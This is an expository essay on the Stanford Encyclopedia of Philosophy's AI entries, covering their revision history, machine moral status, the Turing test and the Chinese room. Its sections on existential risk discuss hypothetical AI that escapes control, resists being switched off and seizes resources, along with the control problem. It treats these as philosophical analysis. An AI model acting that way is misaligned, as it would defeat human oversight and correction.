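# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy on AI ethics, superintelligence, machine minds and rational choice

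## How the encyclopedia is written and revised, and what it has on AI

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is a free online encyclopedia of academic philosophy, published by a research lab in Stanford University's philosophy department. Specialists write the entries and other specialists referee them. The editors call it a dynamic reference work, meaning that authors are responsible for keeping their entries up to date after publication, and referees check the revisions too. In the summer of 2023 it had nearly 1,800 entries. A small number deal with artificial intelligence, and the broadest of these is Vincent C. Müller's entry on the ethics of AI and robotics.

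The project began in September 1995, when John Perry, then director of Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, suggested that the centre put a dictionary of philosophy on the web. Perry had a static dictionary in mind, but Edward N. Zalta turned the idea into an encyclopedia that authors could keep changing, and started to design it. Colin Allen and Uri Nodelman joined in 1998 and introduced many of the systems used to run it, including a program that shows an editor the old and new versions of an entry side by side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Editorial Information*, Zalta and Nodelman were the co-principal editors in June 2024, and Allen, Hannah Kim and Paul Oppenheimer were associate editors.

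Seven grants totaling about $1.84 million supported the encyclopedia between 1998 and 2008. The largest, $528,900, came from the National Science Foundation, and most of the others came from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The encyclopedia also received gifts from the Byrne Foundation in 2007 and the O.C. Tanner Company in 2022. It doesn't charge authors a fee or require readers to subscribe.

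### From invitation to retirement

An entry normally starts with an invitation from a member of the Editorial Board. People without an invitation can write to the editors, who may consider a one-page "pre-proposal". To qualify, they need a doctorate in philosophy or a related discipline and refereed publications on the topic, unless a board member knows their work and vouches for them. The author submits a draft through a password-protected site. One or more of the board's subject editors, or outside referees approved by a board member, then referee it. Authors must engage with constructive criticism before publication, and the editors warn that even an invited entry may not be published.

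The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content* set the normal interval between updates to a published entry at four to five years. Authors should also revise in response to important new research, or to valid criticism from editors, colleagues or readers. The principal editor decides which criticisms are valid, usually after consulting board members, and agrees a timetable for revision with the author. If the author misses it, the editors may retire the entry from the active encyclopedia, leaving the old text in the archives until a revision arrives.

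The encyclopedia's entries keep changing, which makes them awkward to cite. Its software therefore archives a fixed edition of the whole work every quarter, and scholars are supposed to cite that edition. Müller's current bibliography, for example, lists his own earlier text under the Summer 2020 Edition.

Journals mostly rely on authors to submit papers on topics of their own choosing, and rarely update a paper after publication. The encyclopedia's editors instead start from a list of topics and look for someone to cover each one. A journal article is expected to contribute something new, but an encyclopedia entry may raise only objections that have already been published, although the editors tolerate potential objections that merely illustrate the sides of a debate. The referee's main job is therefore to check coverage and balance. One weakness is that the published policies require only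 one referee and do not rule out using the editor who invited the author.

Authors revise their entries less often than the guidelines call for, though still quickly for a reference work of this size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *New in this Archive* (2026) lists about 70 revised entries for the three months to 20 June 2026, and its *What's New* (2026) lists about 75 for the three months to 10 November. At that rate, roughly 300 of the some 1,800 entries are revised each year, which means about one revision per entry every six years. Some of those revisions change only the bibliography.

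### The entries on AI

Several entries are relevant to AI and its ethics, and six of them changed in 2026. The dates below come from the encyclopedia's lists of changes, including *What's New in the Fall 2026 PDF Library* (2026), which separates substantive changes from minor corrections.

| Entry | Author | Publication and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics | Vincent C. Müller | Published 30 April 2020; rewritten 27 March 2026; minor corrections in Fall 2026 |
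| Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence | Claus Beisbart | New on 16 October 2026 |
| Philosophy of Technology | Maarten Franssen and three co-authors | Substantive changes in Fall 2026 |
| The Ethics of Manipulation | Robert Noggle | Revised 31 March 2026 |
| Information Technology and Moral Values | John Sullins | Minor corrections in Fall 2026 |
| Causal Decision Theory | Paul Weirich | Minor corrections in Fall 2026 |

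The encyclopedia also has entries on the Turing test, the Chinese room argument, connectionism (which models the mind with networks of simple connected units) and decision theory. Herman Tavani and Michael Zimmer wrote one on the ethics of search engines.

Beisbart's entry, the newest, is on the epistemology of AI (epistemology is the theory of knowledge). Müller's entry has only one section on that subject. It covers opacity, the problem that neither the people affected by a machine-learning system nor its programmers can tell how it reached an output. Müller cites a 2026 chapter by Beisbart there on the ways machine learning is opaque, so the encyclopedia has given the subject to someone already working on it.

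The two three-month lists from 2026 include no new entry on superintelligence (an artificial system whose intelligence surpasses the human level) or alignment (making a system's values match human ones). Müller covers both in one section of his entry. In his introduction, he calls technical AI safety a highly important task that is closely related to AI ethics but distinct from it, so readers will have to look elsewhere for the technical work on alignment.

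### What changed between 2020 and 2026

Müller's entry is a good test of the revision system because few subjects in the encyclopedia have changed so much between versions. The rewrite came just under six years after the 2020 version. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but the live entry did not mention it for more than three years. Müller predicted in 2020 that it would "soon be quite easy" to create fake text, photos and video from nothing, and that prediction stayed in the entry long after it had come true. The rewritten entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), changes "soon" to "now".

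The main part of the entry had ten sections in 2020 and has ten today.

| Section | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Privacy & Surveillance | Privacy & Data Protection |
| 2.2 | Manipulation of Behaviour | Human Autonomy & Manipulation |
| 2.3 | Opacity of AI Systems | Epistemic Issues: Opacity & Explainability |
| 2.4 | Bias in Decision Systems | Good Decisions: Fairness & Bias |
| 2.5 | Human-Robot Interaction | Human-Robot Interaction |
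| 2.6 | Automation and Employment | Autonomous AI Systems |
| 2.7 | Autonomous Systems | Moral Status, Machine Ethics, Responsibility |
| 2.8 | Machine Ethics | Superintelligence & Existential Risk |
| 2.9 | Artificial Moral Agents | Society, Politics, Economics |
| 2.10 | Singularity | AI Policy |

The treatment of policy has changed the most. In 2020 Müller said he would discuss policy separately for each type of issue. He ended the pages on privacy and manipulation, for example, with European data protection law and the American and Chinese preference for lighter rules. Policy now has one short section at the end because, he says, debates on AI policy have largely separated from philosophy and become political, legal and technical. Philosophers were busy with policy between about 2015 and 2020, when governments and international bodies were drafting "ethical principles", but they matter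 much less now that lawyers are writing regulations.

The section on society, politics and economics is new, but it includes some older material. Employment, which used to have its own section, is now there, as is political propaganda, which moved from the section on manipulation. The environment had only a paragraph in 2020, at the end of the pages on jobs, and now has a subsection with estimates of electricity use. Müller also added material on democracy, global justice, race and gender, and the older philosophy of technology.

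The section titles no longer include "singularity", a supposed point after which AI development is out of human control and hard to predict. The new title puts superintelligence first and adds existential risk, the risk of human extinction. That risk already had a subsection in 2020, so the change is mainly one of emphasis. Machine ethics (ethics for machines as agents) and artificial moral agents used to have separate sections and now share one with moral status and responsibility.

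Under the guidelines, authors should retire old discussions so that entries do not grow with each revision. Müller removed Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. He also removed the entry's two concrete cases of biased systems, which were COMPAS, an American program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and an Amazon recruitment tool that discriminated against women. Losing these cases makes the entry less useful to beginners, because the current pages on bias define its forms carefully but give hardly any examples of biased systems.

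Müller writes that the ordering he proposed in 2020 "appears to have held up reasonably well". This is true of the list of topics, since the first five sections are in the same order and nearly everything from 2020 appears somewhere in the new text. It is less true of the scheme behind the list. In 2020 he grouped the topics by whether AI systems figure as objects (tools that people make and use) or as subjects with an ethics of their own, with the singularity as a last problem. He now orders the entry by ethical problem instead. He also writes that the ethics of AI traditionally had "an unhealthy obsession with individual choice", at the expense of social and political conditions, a criticism that largely applies to his own 2020 table of contents.

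Revision can also introduce errors. In both versions, Müller asks how far you would get in 30 steps if the first were one metre long and each later step were twice as long as the one before. The total is 2³⁰ − 1 metres, or about 1.07 million kilometres, and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. The 2020 version correctly gives the answer as almost three times the distance to the Moon, but the 2026 version gives it as the Moon. The new bibliography also dates a 2024 paper to "10AD". Neither error affects an argument, but the author and the referees missed both.

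### The rules and the entry

Under the encyclopedia's guidelines, an entry should be a neutral survey whose balance reflects that of the literature, and it should avoid value judgments in its own voice. Authors should not write "I" or "we", even to announce what they are about to discuss, and should be sparing with references to their own work. The average length is 12,000 words, and authors who expect to exceed that should contact the editors.

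Müller's entry is roughly 14,000 words without the bibliography, which is only modestly over the guideline length for so wide a subject. He also ignores the rule on the first person, using "we" throughout, often to say what the entry will cover. This matters little to a reader, but it suggests that the editors apply the guidelines loosely.

Neutrality matters more, because Müller states some of his own verdicts in the entry. He writes that data collection by the five largest technology companies "appears to be based on deception", and that "thankfully" people no longer confuse AI ethics with machine ethics. He also doubts that robots in care homes raise much of an issue, since the robots in prospect are for lifting and carrying. He does usually hedge and cite people on several sides. The passage on "surveillance capitalism", for instance, cites a paper defending it.

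Müller can defend his lack of neutrality by pointing to what he thinks such an article is for. He wants to turn vague fears into well-understood problems and to "deflate the non-issues", which requires deciding which issues are non-issues. In 2020 he could add that the field had no authoritative overviews, so he had to propose an order himself. That second argument is weaker now. Müller estimates that more has probably appeared on the subject since early 2020 than in all the time before. With so much literature, an author can report the balance of opinion on most questions and has less excuse for relying on their own judgement instead.

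Müller wrote, co-wrote or edited 17 of the about 370 items in the current bibliography, a little under 5 percent. This count excludes a companion volume edited by Hähnel and Regina Müller, who is a different person. The 2020 bibliography had 10 items by him. In the current text, 18 citations name him, seven of them in the section on superintelligence. In his short history of the field, he also counts a 2012 conference as the first on AI ethics, citing his own editorial, and includes his 2020 entry among the first survey articles.

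Some of this self-citation is unavoidable, because Müller wrote one of the first surveys and a history that left it out would be odd. The guidelines accept that experts will have written widely on their topic and allow them to refer to their own work occasionally, with the editors judging what is proper. Another rule encourages self-citation, because authors may not include unpublished objections in an entry and so must publish their own elsewhere before citing them. Müller does this when he criticises the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He cites his 2022 paper with Michael Cannon against the thesis and, in the same sentence, a 2024 paper by Leonard Dung in its favour.

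The concentration is a better reason for care than the five percent share, which is too small to amount to a showcase. On superintelligence, where opinion is most divided, the person summarising the debate also takes part in it.

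## Moral standing of machines, superintelligence and existential risk

Two older entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cover some of the same ground as Müller's. The central idea of Terrell Ward Bynum's *Computer and Information Ethics* (2001, revised October 2015) is that the ethics of computing should protect and advance human values such as life, health, security, knowledge and freedom. Bynum traces this approach to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded the field in the 1940s. Bynum uses a 1985 paper by the philosopher James Moor to explain why computers raise so many ethical questions. Computers can do anything that people can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations, so they keep giving people abilities that nobody had before. Often no rules exist for using those abilities, a gap Moor called a "policy vacuum".

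John Sullins begins the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Information Technology and Moral Values* with the control of information. Copying a digital file leaves the original in place, so no technical obstacle stops information from spreading, and people have to set the limits on moral or economic grounds. He concludes that people who build information technology may also be building moral systems, whether they know it or not.

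Bynum and Sullins both touch on the moral standing of machines. Bynum describes the information ethics of Luciano Floridi, who thinks that everything in existence is an informational object with at least minimal worth. Sullins discusses David Gelernter, who suggested that moral agency requires consciousness and that we may treat anything without consciousness however we like. Sullins replies that moral agency does not require consciousness, citing as evidence that animals and even nonliving things have certain moral rights. But this only shows that we can have duties to a thing, not whether the thing has duties of its own. Müller's entry adds definitions that separate these two questions. It also sets out an argument for existential risk, whereas Sullins has only a few paragraphs on accelerating change and the singularity.

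### Agents and patients

Müller defines a moral agent as a being that has obligations, and a moral patient as a being to which moral agents have obligations. An adult human is both. A dog is only a patient, because people have obligations to it but do not think it has obligations to them. The standard view is that AI systems are neither, though Müller says this view has been challenged.

Whether a machine could be an agent depends on how "agent" is defined. In the "thick" sense, an agent can deserve praise and blame. It must know about the world, be able to act in it, and be able to act for reasons, especially on preferences it has thought about. It must also be sentient, or able to suffer or feel joy. In the "thin" sense, which comes from engineering, an agent is anything that does something, including a thermostat. Since thick agency requires sentience, people could presumably also wrong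 any machine that could deserve blame.

Müller is tempted to say that current AI has preferences but no real values, because it cannot reflect on its values or change them. He also cites a 2024 paper by Barandiaran and Almendros, who deny that large language models are moral agents, for three reasons: there is no individual agent, the model doesn't generate its own norms, and its interactions don't shape it. The third reason looks weakest, since developers can give a system a memory or train it on its own conversations. Sentience is harder to engineer, and researchers have no agreed test for it.

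Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical machine, which run from the thin sense to the thick one:

- An ethical impact agent is a machine whose use has ethical consequences. Moor's example is the robot jockey, which took the place of child jockeys in camel racing.
- An implicit ethical agent has a design that avoids harm, like a safe autopilot.
- An explicit ethical agent does some ethical reasoning itself, for instance by using formal methods to estimate the utility of its options.
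- A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and can justify them, as an average adult human can.

Machine ethics is supposed to be ethics for machines as the ones who act. Müller argues that in the thin sense it is identical to the ethics of design. An autopilot, for example, counts as an ethical agent because it keeps the plane safe, but engineers decided how it should do that, and investigators will question them if the plane crashes. Asking what the autopilot ought to do is another way of asking how people ought to build it. In the 2020 version, Müller made a similar point about a definition by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who wanted machines to behave acceptably towards their users and perhaps towards other machines. He noted that this definition might cover mere product safety.

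This reduction works well for robot jockeys and autopilots. It is less convincing for a machine that reasons about ethics, because such a machine may reach conclusions its designers did not foresee, and may reason badly even if they built it with care. Even then, the machine may not be to blame, and some philosophers worry that nobody would be. Robert Sparrow raised this "responsibility gap" in 2007, writing about killings by autonomous weapons. Müller points out that a car's maker, its driver, the mechanic and the road authorities already share responsibility for it. He also doubts that someone is responsible for every event, and suggests that the real issue may be who bears the risk.

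### The dispute over robot rights

Robot rights concern machines as moral patients. Some philosophers, including David Gunkel, think people should seriously consider whether current robots must have rights. Mark Coeckelbergh proposes a "relational turn", arguing that if people relate to robots as though they had rights, it may be futile to ask whether they really do. Joanna Bryson opposed robot rights in her 2010 chapter "Robots Should Be Slaves", though she accepts that such rights are possible.

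Müller says that the case for robot rights relies largely on criticizing its opponents and on the fact that people sometimes treat robots as if they had rights. Elsewhere he notes that humans attribute feelings even to clearly inanimate objects that show no behaviour, which makes people's attitudes poor evidence of what they owe a robot. Coeckelbergh could answer that he isn't using attitudes as evidence, since he doubts that there is any fact about moral standing beyond them. But then it is hard to explain why a robot would keep its rights if people stopped caring about it, and even harder to explain why animals would keep theirs.

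Much of this discussion is now about moral status, and Müller sees a trend towards the view that sentience is at least necessary for it. This view conflicts with Floridi's information ethics, which gives some worth to everything, and with Sullins's reply to Gelernter. It also makes building a conscious machine itself an ethical question, because the machine might suffer. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger and others have called for a moratorium on "synthetic phenomenology", the creation of artificial experience.

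Legal personhood is separate from moral standing. A company can own property and be sued although nobody thinks it has feelings, and a legislature could give robots a similar status. The European Parliament has considered doing so to deal with civil liability. The 2020 version quotes Bryson and two co-authors, who called such a law "morally unnecessary and legally troublesome".

### The argument for existential risk

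Müller presents the argument in two steps. AI passes the human level and escapes control, and massive harm, possibly including human extinction, then becomes significantly probable. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. AI will pass the human level of intelligence.
2. Its development will then escape human control.
3. High intelligence does not imply benevolence.
4. Most goals give a system reason to acquire resources.
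5. A superintelligent system could prevail over humans.

The claim that AI will pass the human level used to rest on computing power. The inventor Ray Kurzweil observed that it had doubled about every two years since 1970, and he predicted a singularity by 2045. Müller thinks he was right that people underestimate this kind of growth, and illustrates it with a walk of 30 steps, each twice as long as the one before. Ten steps take you about a kilometre and 20 take you about 1,050 kilometres. After 28 you have covered 268,000 kilometres, the 29th takes you past the Moon, and the 30th brings the total to 2.8 times the distance to the Moon. Slightly more than half of the distance comes from the last step, so it is hard to judge from the early steps how far the walk will go.

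One objection is that exponential growth stops. Sullins quotes Floridi, who pointed out in 2016 that components can only get so small before they melt. This is a good objection to extrapolating from improvements in chips alone, but AI companies could also spend more money on chips. The 2020 version cites an estimate that the computing power available to train a particular AI system grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, whereas doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

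But computing power isn't intelligence, and the more common version of the argument is now about intelligence itself. In 2020 Müller objected that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, so that for any two agents, one is at least as intelligent as the other. If a chess program and a nurse are good at different things, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent, and so no single "human level" to pass. Müller dropped this objection in 2026 without answering it.

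Both versions quote a 1965 passage that provides a good answer. In it, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses *all* the intellectual activities of any human. Such a machine would rank above humans however the different abilities were weighted, so the argument doesn't need a single scale. The objection still counts against anyone who plots a curve of "intelligence" and predicts when it will cross the human level.

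Good also explained how AI development might escape control. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that humans would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Loss of control is therefore a further assumption. The risk depends heavily on how fast machines improve, because slower improvement would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes.

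Floridi and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia have dismissed the singularity as a myth. In a 2016 essay, Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible". Müller took this view more seriously in 2020, allowing that AI researchers who shared it might have good reasons, though they might also just fear bad publicity. He now writes that such critics tried to stop the discussion, which has since become mainstream, and that most predictions of AI's impact in the last five years were underestimates. This doesn't prove that a singularity is coming, but critics who relied on AI stalling have done badly so far.

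Critics call the stories of destruction speculative, but Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that the critics' own "survival stories" are just as speculative. Someone who is confident that humanity will survive has to think that something will prevent the disaster, such as research stalling, governments banning the technology, or the machines turning out to be friendly. This is a fair reply to confident dismissal, but it doesn't make the two sides equally likely to be right, because the argument for extinction fails if any one of its five premises is false. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent, which is still worrying.

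### Whether intelligence brings good goals

The premise that high intelligence does not imply benevolence rests on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition have argued the opposite, that more rational beings would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. Bostrom's reply depends on his definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general" (quoted in *The domain of orthogonality*). Even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at planning without understanding those facts.

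In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, so its premises can't be combined. The claim that AI will reach superintelligence and escape control needs general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis needs only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Using one sense throughout would make at least one premise false, they think, because a generally intelligent machine might ask whether its goal was worth pursuing, and a purely instrumental one might never escape human control. They accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, but they don't attribute that danger to superintelligence.

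Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the possibility of a superintelligence with bad goals against two arguments. The first is that intelligence and the capacity for moral reasoning depend on each other. Dung replies that this misconstrues the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. A fraudster, for example, may understand honesty very well and not care about it. The second argument combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate whoever makes them. Dung thinks this argument misunderstands what internalism implies. Internalism would not by itself guarantee, for example, that a machine makes moral judgments at all.

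Dung has the stronger case here. Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity holds only if a merely instrumental intelligence would stay under control, which is doubtful. To escape control, a machine would have to predict what people will do, plan around them and find ways past obstacles, and these are all instrumental skills. If these skills are enough, the argument for existential risk can use the instrumental sense of "intelligence" throughout, and the charge fails.

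Even so, the orthogonality thesis proves less than people sometimes think. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argues for a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals *can* exist. This is enough to refute the claim that a superintelligence would have to be good. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against inferring that hostile AI is likely because it is possible. How likely bad goals are depends on how developers build and train their systems, which philosophers can't settle by reflecting on the concept of intelligence.

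### Resources and power

According to the premise about resources, even harmless-sounding goals could be dangerous. A superintelligent system told to make paperclips, or to play the best possible chess, would realize that more materials and computing power would help, which is known as instrumental convergence. The 2020 version used the same two examples to make a different point, about King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got what he asked for. Instrumental convergence is more worrying than Midas's badly chosen wish because nearly any goal might be dangerous.

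Even a modest goal, such as making a hundred paperclips, plausibly gives a machine some reason to prevent people from switching it off before it has finished. This is the usual reply to the objection that such a machine would not need vast resources. But a reason to avoid interference is much weaker than a reason to seize everything, and the argument for existential risk needs something close to the latter. Müller says the debate about instrumental convergence is still developing, while positions on existential risk have become entrenched.

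Müller defends the final premise in a single clause, saying that superintelligent systems would have the power to end human existence because they would be more intelligent. This is too quick, because intelligence does nothing without money, machinery or people to carry out a plan, and a critic can fairly ask where a computer program would get them. A defender would say that the system would seek them out, since they are resources that are useful for most goals. If so, the last premise depends heavily on the one before it. Müller notes that the system would not need to be hostile, since it might end humanity out of indifference.

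### Control, and risks that are improbable

If the argument is even roughly right, people need some way to control a system more intelligent than they are. Bostrom calls this the control problem. Müller thinks that controlling a superintelligence once it is in use would be very difficult, even if all it did was answer questions, so most of the discussion is about aligning its values with human ones during design. He describes this as in the spirit of machine ethics. It is again ethics of design, because the obligations belong to the builders.

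Designers would have to decide what values are, which ones to select and how to recognize them in human beings. They would also have to consider misuse, because a system aligned to a malicious owner would still be dangerous. Müller says that an aligned system would need no further control, but only if its values remained stable. Developers can test a system only in situations that they can set up, and a superintelligence would probably face many others. Müller cites no evidence on whether values instilled in training would persist in those situations, so building control in at the design stage remains a goal for now.

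People who think extinction by AI is very unlikely may still give it priority because so much is at stake. Müller says that discussions of existential risk often go with a version of "fanaticism", the view that any chance of a huge long-run benefit, however small, outweighs a moderate and secure benefit. If you multiply the number of lives you might save by the probability of saving them, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 quadrillion future lives is worth 10 billion lives, more than the certain rescue of everyone now alive.

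This is harder to reject than it looks. Most people would give up a guaranteed benefit for a 99.9 percent chance of a vastly larger one, and they would seem to have the same reason to make a similar trade again. After 10,000 such trades, the chance of getting anything is about one in 22,000. But if you accept every trade, anyone who can describe a large enough prize can dictate what you do. Müller cites recent papers on whether fanaticism is acceptable but doesn't take a side, beyond saying that erring towards either risk or caution has bad consequences. The dispute matters only if the probability is tiny. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent can justify a great deal of concern without accepting fanaticism.

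Müller's own case for discussing the risk is more modest. He writes that even philosophers who find the arguments unconvincing should acknowledge that they might be wrong, so the discussion can be worthwhile even if the probability is very low. In 2020 he added, borrowing a phrase from Kant, that philosophy is not on the "secure path of a science". His case is convincing, partly because he asks only for discussion, which takes little effort and is justified by even a small chance of being wrong about human extinction. Justifying a halt to AI research, for example, would require a much better estimate of that chance, which Müller does not offer.

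## Whether machines can think and understand

The argument for existential risk depends on machines planning well, whether or not they understand anything. Four other entries in the encyclopedia deal directly with thinking and understanding. They cover AI as a whole, the Turing test, the Chinese room argument and connectionism.

### What counts as AI

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu define AI as the field devoted to building artificial animals and, for many researchers, artificial persons. They allow that creatures which only appear to be animals or persons may be enough. In the accompanying *Notes to Artificial Intelligence*, they admit that some researchers won't see themselves as doing either, but argue that an intelligent machine has to correspond to animals or humans because these are the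 only intelligent beings found so far. The definition still fits some of their own examples badly, since a program that detects online fraud isn't much like any animal.

They also set out four definitions of AI from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The table lists an advocate of each.

| | Human standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Systems that think like humans (John Haugeland) | Systems that think rationally (Patrick Winston) |
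| Acting | Systems that act like humans (Alan Turing) | Systems that act rationally (Russell and Norvig) |

The two standards can conflict. A machine that pauses over a hard sum and sometimes gets it wrong does well by the human standard and badly by the ideal one.

Russell makes "acting rationally" precise. He treats an agent as a function *f* from what a machine has perceived to what it does. *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*) is the agent's expected utility in a class of environments *E*, where *U* scores how things turn out. A perfectly rational agent is the *f* with the highest *V*, but usually nobody can build one. It is easy to specify an algorithm for perfect chess, for example, but no computer could finish running it. Russell therefore asks only for the best program that a given machine *M* can run:

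*P*_opt = argmax *V*(Agent(*P*, *M*), *E*, *U*), where *P* ranges over the programs that run on *M*.

By this definition, a chess program on a phone could be as great a success for AI as a stronger one on a supercomputer, if each is the best program its machine can run. Neither consciousness nor resemblance to people is part of the definition.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also distinguish philosophical AI from the philosophy of AI. Philosophical AI is engineering that grows out of philosophy. For example, if one sentence says that a second is false, and the second says that the first is true, then each is true if and only if it is false. A philosopher might only propose a solution to this paradox, while someone doing philosophical AI would also write a program that reads the sentences, searches for a contradiction and doesn't find one. The philosophy of AI is about whether machines could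 have minds, which is the subject of the Turing test and the Chinese room.

### Where the entry on AI has dated

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu wrote that in 2018 the most articulate computers couldn't meaningfully debate a sharp toddler, and they expected progress in AI to be "much slower than what most expect". They were sure that engineers would build artificial animals that would take over jobs such as driving and cleaning, but they left open whether machines would ever match persons.

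They also pointed out that IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, couldn't say how many foos you would have if you started with four and then got three bazes "which just happen to be foos". Neither Watson nor the Go champion AlphaGo could read the rules of Go in plain English and write a program to play it. Language models can now do both. In 2006 Trenchard Moore, who had attended the 1956 conference where AI got its name, said he might take the field more seriously once his computer could discuss mathematical problems with him, which computers can now do. The entry's best example of a computer solving an open mathematical problem is a 1996 proof about Robbins algebras, but in 2025 and 2026 AI systems solved many more, some of them far more famous.

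One of the entry's arguments was mistaken as well as outdated. The entry argued that because machine learning consists of fitting a function to pairs of inputs and outputs, it couldn't capture learning by reading, at least for the foreseeable future. But developers train language models on just such pairs, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the output, and the models learn a great deal of what the text says.

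The authors also raise a doubt about Good's intelligence explosion, which is that a computing machine at one level of power cannot create a machine at a higher level. But these levels concern which functions a machine can compute at all, given enough time. Chess programs have improved enormously without moving up a level, and machines that design better AI wouldn't need to move up one either.

One online critic complains that the entry relies too heavily on Russell and Norvig's textbook and sneers at predictions of superhuman AI. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer the first complaint in their notes, saying that the other textbooks cover basically the same topics. This was reasonable in 2018, but they worked from the third edition, from 2009, and a fourth came out in 2020. The second complaint is fair, since they call one forecaster "Pollyannaish" without saying much about what is wrong with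 the forecast. The critic is harshest about a different work, in which Bringsjord argued that P = NP, meaning roughly that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The critic says Bringsjord inferred from a physical system's success on small cases of a problem that it could solve every case. If so, that is a bad mistake, but it doesn't make anything in the entry false.

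### Whether behaviour is enough

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too meaningless to discuss, and in 1950 he proposed a game to replace it. Graham Oppy and David Dowe describe the game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*. An interrogator questions a person and a machine, knowing them only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The machine is meant to pass for the person, while the person tries to help the interrogator.

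Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer with storage of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would play the imitation game well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Oppy and Dowe distinguish this prediction from the test itself, which could last longer or set a different pass mark. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, for instance, describe a version that the machine passes only if the judge does no better than chance.

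By 2000 no program had come close. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent of judges, but the trial was very small, and a program had already fooled half the judges in another small trial in 1991. Oppy and Dowe's discussion of language models stops at GPT-3, from 2020, which they say is "not close" to passing, partly because it "neither perceives nor acts". This reason is strange because Turing's game consists entirely of written questions and answers.

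In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published a much better trial, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose the one they thought was human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it 73 percent of the time. Without the persona they chose it 36 percent of the time, still enough to meet Turing's prediction. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the persona, managed 56 percent. Turing's date was therefore about 25 years too early, and this version of Llama, with 405 billion parameters, takes up thousands of times as much storage as he expected.

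The same trial included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Interrogators chose it as the human 23 percent of the time. A five-minute game with ordinary interrogators is clearly not very demanding, and a longer one with experts would be better evidence.

Turing claimed only that success in conversation gives good grounds for attributing intelligence. Some philosophers have read him as claiming that passing his test is logically sufficient for intelligence. Ned Block's "Blockhead" is a counterexample to that stronger claim. Blockhead is an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation and looks up what to say next. It would pass the test but doesn't seem to be intelligent. Others object that the test is chauvinistic, because something could be intelligent without being able to chat with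 us. This would matter if Turing had said that passing was necessary for intelligence, but Oppy and Dowe point out that he didn't.

Blockhead does little to undermine this weaker claim. A 100-word conversation with ten sensible choices for each word can go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms to store them in. So a real machine that passes must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers.

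Turing also considered an objection from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that is strong enough leaves some true statements unprovable, so any digital computer will answer some questions wrongly or not at all. If humans could answer them all, an interrogator could use one to identify the machine. Turing replied that humans may have similar limits. A more practical reply is that the machine could say it didn't know, as most people would if asked about an unprovable statement of logic.

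### Whether running a program is enough

David Cole's *The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the debate over John Searle's 1980 argument that a machine could converse perfectly and still understand nothing. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the instructions for manipulating the symbols by their shapes and sends back good answers. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle doesn't know what any of the symbols mean.

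His target is "Strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands language. "Weak AI", the view that computers are useful for simulating the mind, is not in dispute. Cole states the argument like this:

1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
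3. Therefore Strong AI is false.

Searle also gave a more general version of the argument that doesn't use the Chinese room. Its premises are that programs consist of formal rules for symbols (syntax), that minds have thoughts with meaning (semantics), and that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. He concludes that no program is sufficient for a mind. The third premise is most of what he needs to prove, and the room is his main support for it.

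According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the instructions, the symbols and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorize everything and do the work in his head. He would then be the whole system but still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger".

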